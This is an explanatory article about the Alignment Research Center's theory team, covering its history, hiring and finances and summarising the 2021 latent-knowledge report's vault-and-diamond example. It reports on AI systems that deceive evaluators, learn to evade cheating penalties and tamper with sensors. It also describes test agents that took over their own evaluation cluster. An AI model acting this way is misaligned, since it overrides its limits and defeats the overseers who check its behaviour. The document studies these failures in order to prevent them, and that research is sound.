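# The Alignment Research Center's theory team and its work on latent knowledge and heuristic explanations

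## What the theory team is and what it has worked on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit research organisation whose mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. Its theory team, which had five full-time researchers in late 2026, works mainly with mathematics. The team wants to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in enough detail to predict what it would do in untested situations. The team cannot yet do this even for very small trained networks, and much of what it publishes sets out problems and proposed approaches for others to work on.

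The Alignment Research Center uses "alignment" to mean "intent alignment", which is training models to be helpful and honest. A powerful misaligned model might instead try to manipulate or deceive people. The definition concerns what a model is trying to do, so an aligned model can still make mistakes, and a very capable model can be misaligned.

### Founding, ARC Evals and the change of directors

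Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and made the new organisation public on 26 April, when he was its only member. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) he wrote that he hoped to build "a small team working productively on theory". He also expected, perhaps quite soon, to implement the resulting techniques and help AI companies adopt them. He thought the work had a good chance of yielding big improvements in alignment within a few years.

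Alongside the theory team, ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and incubated ARC Evals, a project to explore independent evaluations of the most advanced AI models, according to the notices collected in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Barnes's group tested what finished models could do, and in March 2023 she published details of its dangerous-capability evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Accounts from 2023 that credit "ARC" with testing GPT-4 refer to this group. The theory team asked how one might train or inspect a model so that its good behaviour would hold up, and it could reject most ideas on paper without running anything. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would become a separate non-profit, and about two months later it renamed itself METR, for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. Christiano served METR as a technical advisor and board member, though METR's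 profile of him, *Paul Christiano*, lists him as no longer affiliated.

In April 2024 Christiano became Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano describes his role at both as technical lead.

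Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, was the team's most visible senior figure while Christiano was away. He is an author of most of what the team published in that period, including its general overview of October 2024. In the notice of his return, Christiano described Hilton as "remaining" at ARC as vice-president of research. This is consistent with Hilton having already been directing the research, but Christiano did not say there who had held the top post. Christiano was not entirely absent, since he is one of the six authors of a paper on random neural networks that ARC released in 2026.

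Christiano announced his return as executive director on 4 August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he said the research agenda would be his main focus for the next six months and called the work a backup plan in case more ordinary methods of alignment fail. He estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems made the team's labour obsolete. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) reported a similar estimate from him in October. This seems much more cautious than the hopes of 2021, but those were for an improvement that companies could use, which is a lower bar than a general method for explaining trained networks.

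ARC's executive director is also its president and one of its three board members, alongside Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, according to ARC's staff page. Outside ARC, he advises the government centre one day a week and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee.

### Why good behaviour on tests does not settle the matter

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random. Developers run the network on examples and compute a score, called the loss, that is high when the output is poor. They then use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program moves each weight slightly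 in that direction and repeats the process an enormous number of times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

Developers first train a language model on vast quantities of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one specifies how the network should reach its answers. To illustrate what this leaves unknown, Christiano says he can give GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, randomly generated mathematics problems and measure how often it succeeds, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing the network's arithmetic.

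Training examples come from a range of situations, some more common than others, which statisticians call a distribution. A low average loss means that the network does well on that distribution. Distribution shift happens when the inputs in actual use come from a different one. For example, a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass may have learned a good deal about cows, or it may have learned to detect grass. The training loss could be equally low in both cases, and the difference appears only when the photographs change, for example to a cow on a beach. In this case the developer can at least guess what to test. With a large language model, nobody knows the full list of features on which good performance depends, so nobody knows which changes would break it.

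Even without any distribution shift, training for good average performance can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events poorly controlled, as Mark Xu pointed out for the Alignment Research Center in September 2024. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests turn up no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 and 10,000 tests, that chance is about 5%, so 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a service that handled a hundred million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with the same confidence, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

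That calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but they would not under deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it pursues other aims and expects good behaviour to serve them. (A model's aims here are the outcomes that its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations.) Christiano's argument that training could produce such a model is roughly as follows. Current systems can already tell that they are being evaluated. Suppose that a capable model drifts towards an ambitious long-term goal during training. Wide deployment would help with almost any such goal, and a model that looks well-behaved is more likely to be deployed. So the model does whatever makes it look aligned, it scores well, and gradient descent reinforces the drift. Further training may make the model more capable without correcting its goal.

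A model may also simply pursue the score, which does not require long-term goals. When developers penalise cheating, such a model may stop, or it may learn to cheat in ways that escape the penalty. Christiano argued in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that recent models sometimes learn to escape the penalty. He also discussed an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their own evaluation. In his account, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. The incident is therefore better evidence for score-seeking than for deceptive alignment in the strict sense.

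An honest model, a score-seeker and a deceptively aligned model may all give the same answers on the tests. If they do, their losses are equal, and gradient descent, which responds only to the loss, does not favour the honest one. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the bad behaviour appears only when the model has grounds to think it is not being tested. This is why the theory team wants to reason from the weights. Mike Winer, one of its researchers, gives the working rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. He adds that inspecting neurons one at a time would not be enough, since deception would lie in how they interact.

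Researchers disagree about how much of this will matter in practice. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, gave up his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He reasons that developers can fail many times, with tolerable consequences, and learn from each failure. The argument is persuasive for ordinary distribution shift, where failures are visible and often mild. It is less so for deceptive alignment, because if a failure stays hidden until it is serious, developers can't learn from it before then.

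Christiano's view is closer to the optimists' than one might expect. He guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. In the remaining 70 to 80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, though developers might still apply them badly. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since a technical person might do more good by improving existing methods.

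### The documents, 2021 to 2026

The team first worked on latent knowledge, which is what a model represents about the world but does not show in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts security-camera footage. A burglar tampers with the camera and the model predicts footage in which all is well, but something inside the model may register that the footage is false. The visitor who wrote the piece found the idea philosophically sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models.

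From late 2022 the team worked mostly on heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven accounts of why a computation behaves as it does, and on their possible uses. According to Hilton's overview for the center, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), the team no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. The goal changed again in 2025. The team now aims to estimate a network's behavior more efficiently than is possible by running it on random inputs, as the center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains. LessWrong's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* gives dates for many of the main documents.

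| Date | Document | Subject | Named authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | How to train a model to report what it knows | 3 |
| November 2022 | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | Heuristic explanations as an open mathematical problem | 3 |
| November 2022 | *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* | Flagging good results that arise for unusual reasons | 1 |
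| June 2024 | *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* | A way to score explanations | 1 |
| September 2024 | *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | Theorems on hidden triggers in models | 4 |
| September 2024 | *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* | Estimating very rare failures | 1 |
| October 2024 | *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | A consistency condition for estimates | 5 |
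| October 2024 | *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* | Experiments on small language models | 2 |
| October 2024 | *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* | Overview of the agenda | 1 |
| April–May 2025 | *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (three posts) | Critique by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher | 1 |
| November 2025 | *Competing with sampling* | The new goal | at least 3 |
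| January 2026 | *AlgZoo* | Tiny trained models that still lack an explanation | 1 |
| 2026 | Paper on random multilayer perceptrons | Estimating a simple network's average output | 6 |
| 2026 | Post on random products | Extending the estimates to other problems | at least 2 |
| 2026 | *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* | Updated overview of the agenda | 1 |
| August 2026 | *Returning to ARC* | Christiano's case for the agenda | 1 |

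As of 12 November 2026, Winer's overview was the newest item on the Alignment Research Center's list of posts, so Christiano's return had not yet led to a new research document there.

Half of the sixteen entries list only one author, but author counts are a poor guide to who did the work. Hilton alone signed the *AlgZoo* post, for example, but it reports work by at least six other people, some of them visitors and outside collaborators. Hilton's 2024 overview, which was meant to cover all of ARC's most significant published research, includes nothing between the blog posts of late 2022 and the surprise-accounting post of June 2024. Several papers then came out within a few months, shortly after Christiano had left for the government. The timing is weak evidence that his departure caused the change, because he is an author of two of those papers and theoretical work can take years to be published.

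Three questions matter to someone who has to run, join or fund a group like this: what its small size made possible, what it slowed down, and how people outside ARC engaged with its documents. A handful of people can agree to drop a goal without dismantling a large programme, and ARC's theorists have done so more than once, though a determined director might manage the same in a bigger organisation. The quiet stretch of 2023 and early 2024 could reflect a shortage of people, but ARC was also incubating its evaluations group and then separating from it in 2023, and the problems may simply be hard. The third question is whether outsiders solved any of the problems, changed what the team worked on, or mostly read and commented.

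## Hiring for a small team and deciding when to grow

ARC's theory team grew from one person in April 2021 to about five in 2024, and still had five researchers in September 2026. Christiano now expects it to grow fast. Whether rapid growth will work depends partly on what kept the team small before, which could have been a shortage of suitable people, money, or time to supervise newcomers. ARC hasn't published yearly headcounts or application figures, so much of the evidence comes from its hiring notices and tax returns.

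### How many people did theory

Until May 2024, ARC's tax returns also cover the evaluations group, which makes them easy to misread. Cause IQ's profile *Alignment Research Center*, which draws on the returns, lists 28 employees for 2023. Most of ARC's spending that year went to evaluations, and only a small minority of the 28 could have worked on theory.

According to *ARC is hiring!*, ARC had two research staff around the start of 2022, Christiano and Mark Xu. The latent-knowledge report of December 2021 has three authors, so at least one was presumably an outside collaborator. ARC hired its first research intern at about the same time. Give Freely, a site that summarises charities' tax returns, lists eight employees for 2022 across both halves of the organisation. Jacob Hilton was probably among them, since ARC paid him nearly as much in 2023 as in 2024, which suggests he worked there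 for most or all of 2023.

In the summer of 2023, the permanent team was Christiano, Xu and Hilton, with up to three temporary members at a time, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023). ARC's return for that year, republished by the website Siviq, reports that the theory programme hired two staff and hosted five visiting researchers. If both recruits were permanent and started after the summer, the team ended the year with five permanent members.

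The 2024 return, also on Siviq, lists three more full-time hires and about eight visitors. It names Hilton as president and Xu, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte and David Matolcsi as researchers. It also names a "member of technical staff", but ARC had used that title for its evaluations staff. Only these six people earned more than $100,000 from ARC that year. Any other permanent theory researcher therefore worked for less than about eight months, assuming a full-time salary at or above the bottom of ARC's advertised range. Hilton, Xu and all the reported hires would make seven people, so some recruits probably came late in the year or left early.

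There is no headcount for 2025. Hilton and Lecomte are on both the 2024 return and the September 2026 staff page, so they were probably there throughout 2025, but Matolcsi had left by that spring. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 page lists Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as full-time researchers, and Harshita Khera in operations.

| Year | Permanent theory researchers | Interns and visitors |
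|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 in April, 2 by about the end of the year | First intern (year inferred) |
| 2022 | 2 at the start, probably 3 by the end (inferred) | Not known |
| 2023 | 3 in the summer, perhaps 5 by December (inferred) | 5 visitors over the year |
| 2024 | About 5, not counting Christiano, who left in April (inferred) | About 8 visitors over the year |
| 2025 | At least 2 (inferred); probably more | Not known |
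| 2026 | Probably 4 before August (inferred), 5 in September | Not known |

The total stayed stable despite considerable turnover. Of the five theory researchers on the 2024 return, only Hilton and Lecomte were still on the staff page in September 2026.

### Whom ARC looked for and how it tested them

In its first hiring round, in early 2022, ARC wanted one or two more researchers. It looked for people who enjoyed proposing algorithms and then finding counterexamples to them, the method used in its latent-knowledge report. Applicants did not need a research background, though experience designing algorithms or proving theorems helped. They had a two-hour remote interview and then a day on site, and ARC preferred a longer trial if the applicant could manage one. It offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year and paid interns $15,000 a month. After the round closed, ARC kept accepting applications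 on a rolling basis, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the notice, *ARC is hiring*.

By mid-2023 the work had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. ARC now put more weight on a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and said that applicants need not have worked on AI alignment before. The new process had three stages:

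- a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer-science puzzles
- a half-hour non-technical phone call
- a one-day interview on site

ARC aimed to give applicants a final decision within six weeks. Most successful applicants would come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to stay. It would hire people directly into full-time positions only if they had a research record that outsiders could easily judge.

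The long trial makes sense because much of ARC's research lay between a formal problem and an informal question, and part of the job was to work out what the question should be. An hour-long puzzle with a known answer can screen out people who lack the mathematics, but it is little help in predicting whether someone will make progress over two months on a problem that nobody has stated properly. A trial also costs fairly little money, about $35,000 for ten weeks at the 2022 intern rate.

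Visiting researchers took up more of the senior researchers' time. ARC's researchers typically met an adviser about twice a week. If each of the eight visitors in 2024 stayed for ten weeks on that schedule, the permanent team held about 160 of these meetings, in addition to reading the visitors' work and choosing problems for them.

In January 2024 ARC announced that it had paused hiring and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. Until then, it would accept expressions of interest but not process them. It gave no reason for the pause. The 2024 return records three full-time hires and about eight visitors, more than in 2023, so ARC seems to have kept taking people who had already applied. Some of the hires may also have come after applications reopened. ARC may have paused because it had as many newcomers as it could supervise, but Christiano's upcoming departure or the separation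 from its evaluations group could also have been the reason.

ARC had reopened hiring by about April 2025, when the current wording of its hiring page seems to have been in place. It offers visiting positions year-round, usually for ten weeks, and says that most of its team members first came as visitors. Hilton is also listed as a mentor with MATS, a programme that trains new AI-safety researchers, which may have brought ARC other candidates.

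It is hard to tell how high ARC's hiring bar is. In 2023 ARC wrote that it was "excited to hire people who could contribute to our research agenda", which describes the aim more than a standard. On its current page, ARC says only that direct permanent hiring has "significantly higher requirements" than a visit. Without the number of applicants, outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate.

ARC reported five theory hires and about thirteen visitors over 2023 and 2024, which allows a rough estimate of how many visitors go on to join. If every hire had first been one of those visitors, about 38% of visitors would have joined, somewhat below the half that ARC expected. The true rate could be lower, because some hires may have joined without visiting first, or higher, because some 2024 visitors may have joined in 2025. There is even less evidence for the 2022 round. The permanent team grew by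 one person between that round and the summer of 2023, which is at the low end of what ARC wanted.

### Whether money was the limit

ARC spent little on theory compared with evaluations. The theory programme cost $938,180 in 2023 and $1,880,951 in 2024. ARC as a whole spent about $9.1 million in 2024, including nearly $4.5 million that it passed to METR as part of their separation. The theory team had about five permanent researchers, so its 2024 spending comes to roughly $375,000 per researcher, including the cost of visitors. The 2023 figure is artificially low because Christiano worked full-time that year without pay. A funder who wanted to set up a similar team would probably have to pay its most senior member.

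Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work, gave ARC general grants of $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. In July 2025 it still listed only these two grants to ARC. Cause IQ also records $1.5 million of general support from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, $1.25 million for alignment research from Good Ventures, and about $1.8 million from Founders Pledge for the evaluations team alone. The Good Ventures money is probably the November grant, since Good Ventures funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

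Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* describes Open Philanthropy as the main funder, but Open Philanthropy's two listed grants total $1.5 million, and ARC's revenue from 2021 to 2024 was about $20 million. Unless Open Philanthropy also gave money by other routes, most of ARC's income came from elsewhere.

The foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, gave ARC an early grant of $1.25 million, which ARC later returned on ethical grounds. ARC's tax filings are consistent with this, since they show a liability of exactly that size at the end of 2022 and none a year later. The sum was large for a group that spent about $1.4 million in all of 2022, but ARC still ended that year with about $3.4 million in net assets.

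At the end of 2024, after the evaluations group had left, ARC had $3.3 million. That would have paid for the theory programme at its 2024 cost for about 21 months, or about 16 if ARC's management costs stayed the same. So lack of money probably did not stop ARC from hiring one or two more researchers in 2024, but a team twice the size would have used up the reserve within a year. Grantable, another site that compiles charity returns, had no figures later than 2024 when it updated in April 2026, so ARC's finances before the current expansion are unclear.

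### Few people or many

The main reason to keep such a team small is so that everyone can judge the whole agenda. In 2023 ARC's researchers mostly worked on their problems alone, but they spent a significant part of their time deciding what to prioritise, often at a weekly meeting of the whole group. ARC wanted new members to help with this. Its plan has changed several times, and someone who understands only one theorem cannot easily tell whether it still matters after a change. Keeping everyone informed also gets harder as a group grows, because the number of pairs who need to follow each other's work rises from 10 in a team of five to 45 in a team of ten.

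A larger team could try more approaches at once, would have more people to catch mistakes, and would rely less on its founder. ARC's record after Christiano left suggests that the team had not depended on him from day to day. The 2024 return lists him only as a board member working a quarter of an hour a week, down from 40 hours the year before. ARC still hired three researchers and published several papers that year. It changed its main goal in 2025, while Hilton was executive director, the title given in MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

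So the team could run without its founder. It is less clear whether it could have found its direction without him, since it was still building on ideas he had helped set out, and the plan to expand quickly came only when he returned. A funder worried about this dependence should probably look more at where new research directions come from than at who signs the papers.

Error-checking is harder to assess from outside. The warning sign would be a serious flaw in the agenda that the team missed, or noticed but did not address, until someone else pointed it out. Matolcsi's 2025 critique is the nearest case. He had been a paid researcher at ARC the year before, so the team had included someone who could form such objections, but he published them only after leaving. That might mean his colleagues had not taken them seriously enough, or just that he had more time to write. Hiring more people would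 not necessarily help, because people who join to work on an agenda have some reason to defend it. ARC also had a source of criticism outside its own staff, since in 2023 it shared an office with several other alignment groups, including Redwood Research.

An understaffed team would have well-defined problems that it thought worth solving but that nobody was working on. ARC had some in 2023, and it offered a prize for one set of them, on filling in the missing entries of a matrix. But it also called those problems unusually difficult, so more staff might not have solved them. The run of papers in late 2024 came when the team had more staff and visitors than before. This is some evidence that extra people helped, although the smaller team may have done much of the work behind those papers.

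Growth may also leave senior researchers spending their time on supervision and administration, and newcomers may leave before they have contributed enough to justify the effort of training them. ARC shows some sign of both problems. Christiano now wants to hand over a large amount of management, and three of the five theory researchers from 2024 had left within two years. The departures don't necessarily mean that ARC hired badly, since researchers often move and ARC has not published the reasons these three left. But in a team of five, each departure removes a fifth of the people who understand the whole agenda.

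Supervision seems more likely than money to have limited hiring in 2023 and 2024. That would explain why ARC closed applications while it still had money in reserve and was still taking in visitors. A shortage of suitable applicants seems less likely, because a team that could not find good people would have had little reason to stop looking. ARC has said little about this, so these explanations are uncertain.

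### The plan to grow in 2026

When Christiano came back in August 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that "we'll likely grow rapidly over the next few months". He gave no target size. ARC advertised for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and Christiano said another hiring round for researchers would open within a few months.

The chief of staff would manage everything except the direction of research, including the hiring process, the operations lead, and tasks such as fundraising and communication that would otherwise fall to Christiano. The role makes sense for a director who spends a day a week at a government centre. It also deals with the administrative part of the supervision problem, but a chief of staff cannot tell a new mathematician whether an approach is promising.

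Hiring an automation lead is another way to increase the team's capacity. ARC's researchers already use AI systems extensively in their technical work. The lead would build better tools, make the team's use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. If this goes well, each researcher could try more ideas without the team training more colleagues. Someone would still have to check the results, so the few people who understand the agenda might spend their time reviewing AI output instead of supervising visitors.

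ARC has little time to hire in its usual way. Christiano thinks that if ARC's current technical bet is going to fail, the team has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Under the practices ARC has described, an application takes up to six weeks and a visit about ten, so a researcher would become permanent roughly four months after applying. Someone who applied in November 2026 would become permanent in March 2027, seven months after Christiano's announcement, and would still be fairly new to the work. To gain much from new researchers within those 6 to 12 months, ARC would have to hire more people directly or give visitors important problems straight away.

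ARC showed little public sign of growth by the autumn. Its staff page in September still listed five researchers and one operations person. On its hiring page in November, ARC listed no chief of staff post and invited only tentative interest from automation engineers, with no timeline for hiring them. That wording contradicts Christiano's announcement and seems to date from 2025, so it is probably left over from before his return. ARC may have made appointments it had not yet listed, and three months is a short time to fill senior posts.

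## Setting out a problem on paper in the 2021 latent-knowledge report

In December 2021, ARC released its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report set out the problem of how to train an AI model to report its latent knowledge when people can't check its answers. It worked through nine ways of solving the problem and described, for each, a situation in which it could fail, but did not offer a solution. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and collaborated on the writing, so Christiano and Xu probably did most of the research behind the report.

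### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The report's main example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices that work together in complicated ways to stop thieves. A person can watch the camera feed but can't operate the devices well enough, so an AI system operates them.

The core of this system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

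Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap a thief. Another might replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted footage would look just as good. The search ranks sequences only by their predicted footage, so it may well pick one that loses the diamond.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is worth installing more cameras or sending someone to look, but they don't want to rely on these checks. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat all the sensors at once, and in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the human inspectors and write their report for them. The researchers would also rather avoid people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

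"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead proposes using information that the predictor already contains. To predict that a camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output attached to the same internal calculations, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

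Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something. Informally, they look for a feature of the model's computation that reliably accompanies the fact, where this link partly explains why the model predicts well. In the vault example, the feature might be a pattern of numbers that appears whenever a plan corrupts the camera and that the model needs to predict the footage correctly.

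They state the goal more exactly. A developer starts with a model M and a training procedure that gives it a low loss. A solution to the problem is a modified model M⁺, with its own training procedure, that does everything M does and can also answer a question Q in ordinary language. It has to meet these conditions:

- Training and running M⁺ take about as much computation as training and running M.
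- The loss of M⁺ on the original task is about the same as that of M.
- M⁺ never gives an answer A when it unambiguously knows that another answer A′ is better.

The limit on cost exists because developers would be tempted to skip a safe method that was much more expensive than an unsafe one. The limit also rules out several ideas that might otherwise work.

### Why two different reporters get perfect marks

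People can't train the reporter on the plans that matter most, because they don't know the right answers for them, but they can label easier cases. For example, if a weak AI operates the vault, a person can follow everything it does, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on these cases and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as plausible at first sight, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer.

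To see how it could fail, they imagine that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities governing each dependence. The predictor fixes the variables for the current footage and the proposed actions, calculates the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the future footage. The people who label the data also use a Bayes net, but with different variables. For instance, a person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

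Let z be everything the predictor has computed, v the footage before and after the plan, and a the actions. Two quite different reporters are possible.

The direct translator computes its answer, T(z), from z. It uses a rule to turn the predictor's variables into human ones, for example by checking each point in space for the diamond and noting whether that point is inside the vault.

The human simulator ignores most of z. It calculates what a person would conclude from the predicted footage v and the actions a alone. Its answer is H(v, a).

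The training labels come from people who look at v and a and say what they think happened. Every label therefore equals H(v, a), and the human simulator matches all of them. If the developers have included only cases that people judge correctly, H(v, a) is also the true answer. T(z) is the true answer too, as long as the predictor has modeled the scene correctly. Both reporters then have zero loss, so the data don't steer gradient descent toward one rather than the other.

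| Case | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan that works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft that people notice | No | No | No | No |
| Theft that fools the person labelling | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theft hidden by a plan too complicated to label | No | None | No | Yes |

A careful developer would try to train only on cases like those in the top two rows. If a case like the one in the third row slips in, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it copies the mistake. With 10,000 labels and one mistake, the human simulator would match all 10,000, while the direct translator would match 9,999. The harm appears in the last row, where the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the search can choose plans that fool people.

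Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for general readers, makes the same point with a language model. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, the model may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because such sentences often continue that way. Developers can mark that answer wrong and an accurate one right. But a model that learned to tell the truth and one that learned to say what the developers believe would both pass, as long as the developers made no mistakes. If they did make one, only the second model would match all their marks.

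### Proposing strategies and looking for counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors describe their method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.

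The builder can then object that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or argue that training would find the good reporter. If either argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The vault, the two Bayes nets and the human simulator make up one complete round.

The breaker's story doesn't need to be likely. If a predictor could work the way the breaker describes, the strategy has to work in that case too. But the failure has to be clear-cut, which means that the model understands the question and represents the right answer but gives one that is plainly wrong. A stolen diamond qualifies, but a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

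"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that honest answers to mundane questions, such as whether people are alive, healthy and free from interference, might be enough for safety. If people can tell these things, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. The work also bears on deceptive alignment, where the task is again to make training prefer an honest model to another with the same loss.

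Most rounds stay informal. The builder starts with a general idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. The builder adds detail only if the breaker finds this difficult. Both sides must be able to make their claims more precise on request, as a mathematician may skip proof steps they could fill in.

### Changing the training data

The simplest strategy fails because the labels contain only what an observer would conclude. A natural improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the wrong answer,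 while the direct translator gets the right one.

The breaker replies with a better simulator. It still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any one person, so it checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. On the training data, it fails only when the predictor itself has missed the trick. The direct translator fails in those cases too, so the two reporters again perform equally well there. Later, the AI finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using a fact about transistors that no human knows. No amount of reasoning with human concepts would reveal this, so the improved simulator reports that all is well.

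If the problem is that people lack some concepts, AI assistants might teach them those concepts. Researchers had already proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification, which breaks hard questions into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues argue that the strategy fails even if these methods work perfectly. Gradient descent found the predictor's concepts because they made good predictions, and people may not be able to learn them through ordinary science with a similar amount of compute. For example, a system that explained why each protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicted the fold. The assistants would then exceed the compute limit before people understood everything the predictor represents.

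The builder's next idea is to let gradient descent improve the human model directly. In imitative generalisation, a program searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. A person then adopts the changed picture and uses it to label the data. This removes the gap between science and gradient descent, but the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". The person could then predict footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond is there.

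This leaves the builder with a purer form of the original difficulty, in which a person has a model that predicts well and needs to know how its parts correspond to familiar things. The report calls this special case ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world. ARC was very unsure how much of the difficulty this case contained, and gave 5% and 50% as possible shares.

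### Penalising the human simulator

Better labels can't separate two reporters that give the same answers on every case a person can label. The remaining strategies therefore depend on how the reporter computes its answers. Training minimises the reporter's loss plus λ times a penalty, where λ sets the penalty's weight. When both reporters have a loss of zero, training should produce the one with the smaller penalty, so the builder has to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

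Penalizing complexity is attractive because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question would make each dictionary shorter, since a reporter that deals only with diamonds needs few entries.

In the counterexample, the complexity of the human simulator depends on the human model and stays the same however large the predictor becomes, while a translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of rigid bodies, counting the people in it is fairly simple. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each step to a lower level may add another layer of translation. Once the translator is more complex than the human model, the penalty starts to favour the dishonest human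 simulator.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that its physics example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. It also gives a version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The "humans" in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain changes in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To say where an object is, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the direct translator is the more complex reporter. This shows that the counterexample is coherent, but it doesn't show how often a trained neural network would be like this.

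A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the whole scene, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already calculated. A large predictor also makes translation slower, because with 10 trillion variables even a simple lookup might involve a great many. But it does more of the inference in advance, and the translator can reuse that work while the simulator can't.

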